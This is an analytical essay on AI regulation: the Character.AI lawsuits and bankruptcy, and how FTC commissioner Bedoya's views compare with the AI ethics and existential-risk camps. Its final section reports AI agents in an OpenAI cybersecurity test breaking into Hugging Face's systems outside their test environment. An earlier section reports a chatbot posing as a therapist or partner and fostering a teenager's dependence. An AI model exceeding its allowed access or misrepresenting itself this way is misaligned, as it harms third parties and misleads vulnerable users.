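### Character.AI in court and in bankruptcy

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021. At Google they had worked on LaMDA, the language model that another engineer there declared sentient in 2022. Google rehired both founders in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal that included a licence to some of Character.AI's technology, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*.

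The family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024, was the first to sue. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a character based on *Game of Thrones*, Dawn reported. She also said that the chatbot had misleadingly presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and a psychotherapist, according to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026). Her account combined the false credential of the first invented case with the dependence of the second. Other families sued in Colorado, New York and Texas.

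The families relied on existing law, including negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle, without admitting liability in the court filings, so no court has decided whether the design caused the deaths and injuries or was deceptive. The suits seem to have changed the product. In October 2025, as more were filed, Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. Nolan notes that the families' lawyers worried about how suddenly losing access would affect teenagers who had become dependent.

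On 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026) reported that the company estimated its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million. It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy, because the chief executive also blamed operational problems and the terms of the settlements are secret.

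In December, Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. The company plans to keep the service running and will receive adult users' accounts and chat histories but no data from users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. If the court approves the sale, the company will take over records of intimate conversations that people had with characters they may have regarded as friends.

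### The case against chatbot rules

Some critics think that lawmakers are reacting too broadly to cases like these. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026 and objected that many of them treat general-purpose assistants like companion chatbots. ITIF also expects that a vague duty to prevent harm would lead companies to block too much, so that teenagers lose access to useful information about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. That could be a serious loss, since ITIF cites estimates that one in eight adolescents ask chatbots for mental-health advice and that shortages of mental-health professionals affect over 122 million Americans.

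This is a good argument against bans and loose definitions, but a weak one against Bedoya's narrower proposals. A chatbot can comfort a teenager at three in the morning without claiming to be licensed or sounding hurt when the teenager logs off. ITIF itself supports crisis referrals, standards for chatbots that offer professional services, and clear labels on paid content. It disagrees with Bedoya about warning labels, which it considers mostly ineffective, and would leave more decisions to parents.

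The free-speech objection is harder to answer. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court has given video games full First Amendment protection, and argues that companies shape a chatbot's answers much as an editor would. The article is about a July 2026 FTC proposal to treat undisclosed steering of AI outputs as deception, and it does not dispute the case against DoNotPay's advertising. An essay from AEI, a conservative think tank, applied the objection to companion chatbots, arguing that Garcia's suit did involve speech and that rare tragedies shouldn't produce bad law. In May 2025 the judge in that suit declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Because the case settled, no higher court will review her decision.

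Regulators can answer this objection fairly easily for the false licence, because the First Amendment doesn't protect false commercial claims, though they would still have to persuade a court that the chatbot's words are the company's commercial speech. The hurt goodbye is harder to regulate, since the company could defend it as dialogue in an interactive story. Regulators would probably do better to target features that aren't dialogue, such as rewards that a child can unlock only by chatting for longer.

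## How his stance compares with the AI ethics and existential-risk camps

The campaign for a pause published its open letter two weeks before Bedoya's keynote, and four ethics researchers published the best-known reply five days before he spoke. They were all reacting to the same models as Bedoya.

### What each camp asked for in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It said developers were racing to build digital minds that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". The letter warned of losing control of civilisation, though the first dangers it listed were propaganda and the loss of jobs. It proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the pause to write protocols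 that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and also called for new regulators, audits, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes.

The extinction statement of 30 May was much vaguer and only one sentence long. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no argument or proposal, which probably made it easier to sign. The center said it was also "crucial" to deal with the damage AI was already doing.

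The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied that the ideology behind the letter ignored "the actual harms resulting from the deployment of AI systems today", as Coldewey (2023) reported in *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*. They meant exploited workers, data theft, and the concentration of power in fewer hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model architectures, and answer for what their products produce. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they also objected to describing models as if they were minds: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

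### Where Bedoya stood

| | Ethics researchers | Bedoya | Pause letter and extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is catastrophe plausible? | No, a fantasy | He did not see the threat in 2023 | Yes |
| What comes first? | Exploitation and concentrated power | Automated decisions and fraud, later also workers and chatbots | Control of the most powerful models |
| Who gains from the talk? | The pause letter's backers | Companies that want to seem beyond the law's reach | No stated view |
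| What should happen? | Disclosure, labelling, liability | Enforcement of existing law, plus new privacy and workplace laws | A pause, new regulators, audits, liability |

Bedoya shared most of the ethics camp's list of harms. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender named wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages. He also shared the camp's favourite remedy, disclosure. In the same week that the four researchers called for it, he criticised OpenAI for withholding details of GPT-4. The affinity predates his work on technology. He told Hendrix that he had started out in farm labour and civil rights, and found the same pattern in tech policy: "dispersed people who are up against concentrated power".

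He still thought that way in April 2025, at the hearing recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Asked about software that helps landlords set rents, he described allegations that landlords had pooled their data through it and had also phoned each other. The algorithm mattered to him because it allegedly let landlords act together.

Bedoya's description of the models was closer to the pause letter's. Its signatories warned of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", and his story about language models that had picked up chess fits that description. Bender and her co-authors thought this sort of language exaggerated what the systems could do.

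The camps also argued about motives. Mitchell, then chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI" (the Future of Life Institute), according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave it about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. This funding is a reason to read the letter carefully, but it is weak evidence about whether the letter was right. Bedoya, for his part, was suspicious of companies that wanted to look unregulated.

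By 2025 he was suspicious of AI executives' predictions too. In *Fired FTC commissioners on fighting for their jobs back*, an episode of The Verge's *Decoder* podcast, Patel told him that companies claimed to be building a "digital god" and replacing doctors. Bedoya called the idea of a future without doctors "idiocy" and asked how many people in the audience had a printer that worked well. He said the head of a company worth about half a trillion dollars should not get away with predicting that sentience would soon emerge. Nobody familiar with the technology took this seriously, he said, "unless there are other things going on". He compared such executives to a man at a chili cook-off who warns everyone that his chili could get crazy, and called their claims puffery.

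The FTC generally doesn't sue over puffery, exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. The word also fits badly with Bedoya's 2023 keynote, in which he used developers' own statements of fear against them. If those statements are only salesmanship, they are poor evidence that the developers knew their product was dangerous. The interview puts him nearer to the ethics camp than the keynote did. But he was answering a question about doctors and lawyers, and he did not discuss extinction or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The printer joke is also a weak argument, because AI was improving much faster than printers ever did.

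FTC staff had been blunter than Bedoya in January 2025, while he was still a commissioner. They wrote on the agency's technology blog that "speculation about human extinction is well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns", and associated that risk with "some sort of AI agent or cyborg of the future". This was mostly a statement about the agency's job, and it left open whether the danger was real. Bedoya had said that he personally didn't see the threat.

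### Proof of harm and proof of safety

Bedoya came closest to the existential-risk camp when he talked about the burden of proof. At State of the Net in 2024, he compared two documents on social media and teenagers' mental health. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, asked whether there was enough evidence that social media was harmful, while Surgeon General Vivek Murthy asked whether there was enough evidence that it was safe. When evidence is thin, the answer to both questions can be no, and the side with the burden of proof loses. Bedoya accepted that the FTC had to prove harm in court, but he preferred Murthy's question for best practices.

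With existential risk, almost everything depends on who bears the burden of proof. Regulators who wait for proof that AI has caused a catastrophe will act too late, but developers who must prove safety may never release anything, because testing cannot rule out every bad behaviour in a general-purpose model. The pause letter's signatories put the burden on developers, and wrote that the confidence they required should grow with "the magnitude of a system's potential effects".

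Their standard, "beyond a reasonable doubt", comes from criminal trials, where the prosecution has to meet it. In a footnote, they cite as precedent a set of OECD principles with a much milder standard, that AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". That is fairly close to the duty Bedoya thought companies already had to take reasonable measures against foreseeable harm.

He differed from the letter on what should happen while safety remains unproven. In the same interview, Lima-Strong asked whether states were right to ban younger teenagers from social media or require their parents' consent. "Absolutely not," Bedoya said. He thought teenagers would find a way around such laws and doubted the laws would survive a First Amendment challenge. He told Hendrix he preferred a proposal from Ireland's media regulator to switch off by default recommendations based on traits such as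 ethnicity or political beliefs. He liked it partly because it banned nothing. He also liked the British idea of making companies, rather than parents, responsible for protecting teenagers' wellbeing.

Even where Bedoya wanted companies to show that a product was safe, he would have left it on sale with safer settings, whereas the pause letter's signatories wanted developers to stop first. His approach is reasonable for a social network, because a regulator can change a bad default later, but it would be much less reassuring for a system that its developer might be unable to switch off.

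### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

The four ethics researchers called it dangerous "to distract ourselves" with visions of utopia or apocalypse. The editors of *Nature* similarly wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, disputes their editorial. Bedoya made the narrower complaint that the debate over sentience obscured the point. That debate is separate from the one over extinction.

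In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone constant. Some participants read five headlines and short summaries about AI catastrophe, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated different outcomes, for example by how likely they were or how much they would matter.

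Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which they still rated as more likely than catastrophe. There was a hint of distraction in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The researchers found no such drop in the third and largest experiment. A big effect on ordinary readers therefore looks unlikely, at least from seeing a few headlines once.

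But a survey of individuals can't detect crowding out in legislatures and foundations, where it would do the most damage. A person can rate two dangers highly at once, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. For this reason, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of humanlike AI, leaves open the question of funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

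*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that anyone who wants to show crowding out at that level has several things to prove. Even if investment in AI rose as talk of extinction spread, a critic would still have to show that the talk caused the investment and that the investment drew effort away from present harms. The paper also raises the possibility that regulating present harms lowers existential risk, which would remove some of the supposed competition.

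The FTC brought the Rite Aid case six months after the extinction statement made headlines, so the statement evidently didn't stop the agency from working on present harms. This is weak evidence, because the FTC's statute would have led it to such cases anyway. Some people in 2023 declined to choose between the camps. Alondra Nelson, a former Biden administration official, cited a working group that wanted urgent attention for both present harms and uncertain future ones, according to VentureBeat.

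Campaigners who fear catastrophe may raise more public concern by talking about Bedoya's subjects. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long. They report that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and their tests with 1,063 respondents supported this.

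### Law that acts after the injury

The objection that enforcement comes too late doesn't depend on anyone being distracted. Consumer protection law works mostly by penalising one company so that others take more care. It can't do this after an extinction, and it would work badly even for much smaller disasters, because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth.

Bedoya replied that companies must prevent reasonably foreseeable harms, and that duty applies before anyone gets hurt. FTC staff made the duty more concrete in their January 2025 post by telling companies to assess and reduce risks before and during deployment. They cited Rite Aid's failure to check the accuracy of its cameras beforehand as an example of what not to do.

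The duty may come early, but enforcement is slow. The FTC sued Rite Aid about three years after the company stopped using face recognition. Bedoya told Hendrix that investigations take time because the agency has to obtain and process documents and give companies due process. He also said the United States spends far less per person on the FTC than comparable countries spend on their agencies. Slaughter complained in the *Decoder* interview that after-the-fact enforcement in antitrust "is long, slow, and takes forever". A late case against a pharmacy can still protect future customers, but it is of little use when the harm is irreversible.

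It is also harder to judge what is foreseeable or reasonable with the most advanced AI models. A judge can decide whether a retailer should have tested its cameras, because testing cameras is a familiar practice. The developer of a model more capable than any before it could take every precaution common in the industry and still make a serious mistake. That is a good argument for the outside audits and specialised regulators that the pause letter's signatories wanted, and the FTC has no general power to license a model before a company trains it. Bedoya was willing to ask Congress for new powers in other areas. He told Hendrix that decisions about pay, housing and medical treatment needed "clear rules of the road".

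### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems, as the independent evaluator METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026). This was a present harm, since it had happened and had an identifiable victim. It was also a case of AI systems acting outside their developer's control, which the existential-risk camp had warned about for years. It was still very far from a catastrophe, and people can reasonably disagree about how much we can learn from it about one.

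California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026). The allegation is similar to Bedoya's 2023 argument that unpredictability is rarely a defence. The state could also cite the extinction statement signed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, although a general fear of extinction doesn't prove that OpenAI should have foreseen this break-in. However, a company that tests agents on hacking knows that they might hack something. OpenAI's better defence is probably that its precautions were reasonable by the standards of the time.

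The FTC's position shifted as well. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, contrasts Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case with his remarks on 25 September 2026 that companies answer for what their agents do. Ferguson thought regulators should apply existing law first and seek new laws only if it proved insufficient, much as Bedoya had argued about AI in general. He also accused companies of using humanlike language about agents to escape liability. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had made nearly the same complaint in 2023, from a very different political position.

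Ferguson said that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool. The comparison works well when an agent follows its instructions, but it is less helpful when an agent does something nobody asked for. In that case, Bedoya's question about reasonable precautions seems more useful. The FTC appears to be asking a similar question. Zweifel-Keegan cites reports that the agency has opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, covering safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments.

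Not all older laws cover this. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking statutes are poorly suited to agents. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer, so there may be no offender if no human intended the break-in. Section 5's unfairness test doesn't require intent, which makes it more useful here than the hacking law. But the FTC would still have to show an injury to consumers, and the direct victim was another company.

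Deception may give the FTC an easier case. In the last week of September, leading AI developers made safety commitments at the White House, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC can enforce such promises. If a company publicly claims to contain its AI agents but doesn't, the FTC can compare the claim with the practice, as it did with DoNotPay's robot lawyer. The FTC would not need to decide how likely extinction is, but it could not use this approach against a company that had promised nothing.
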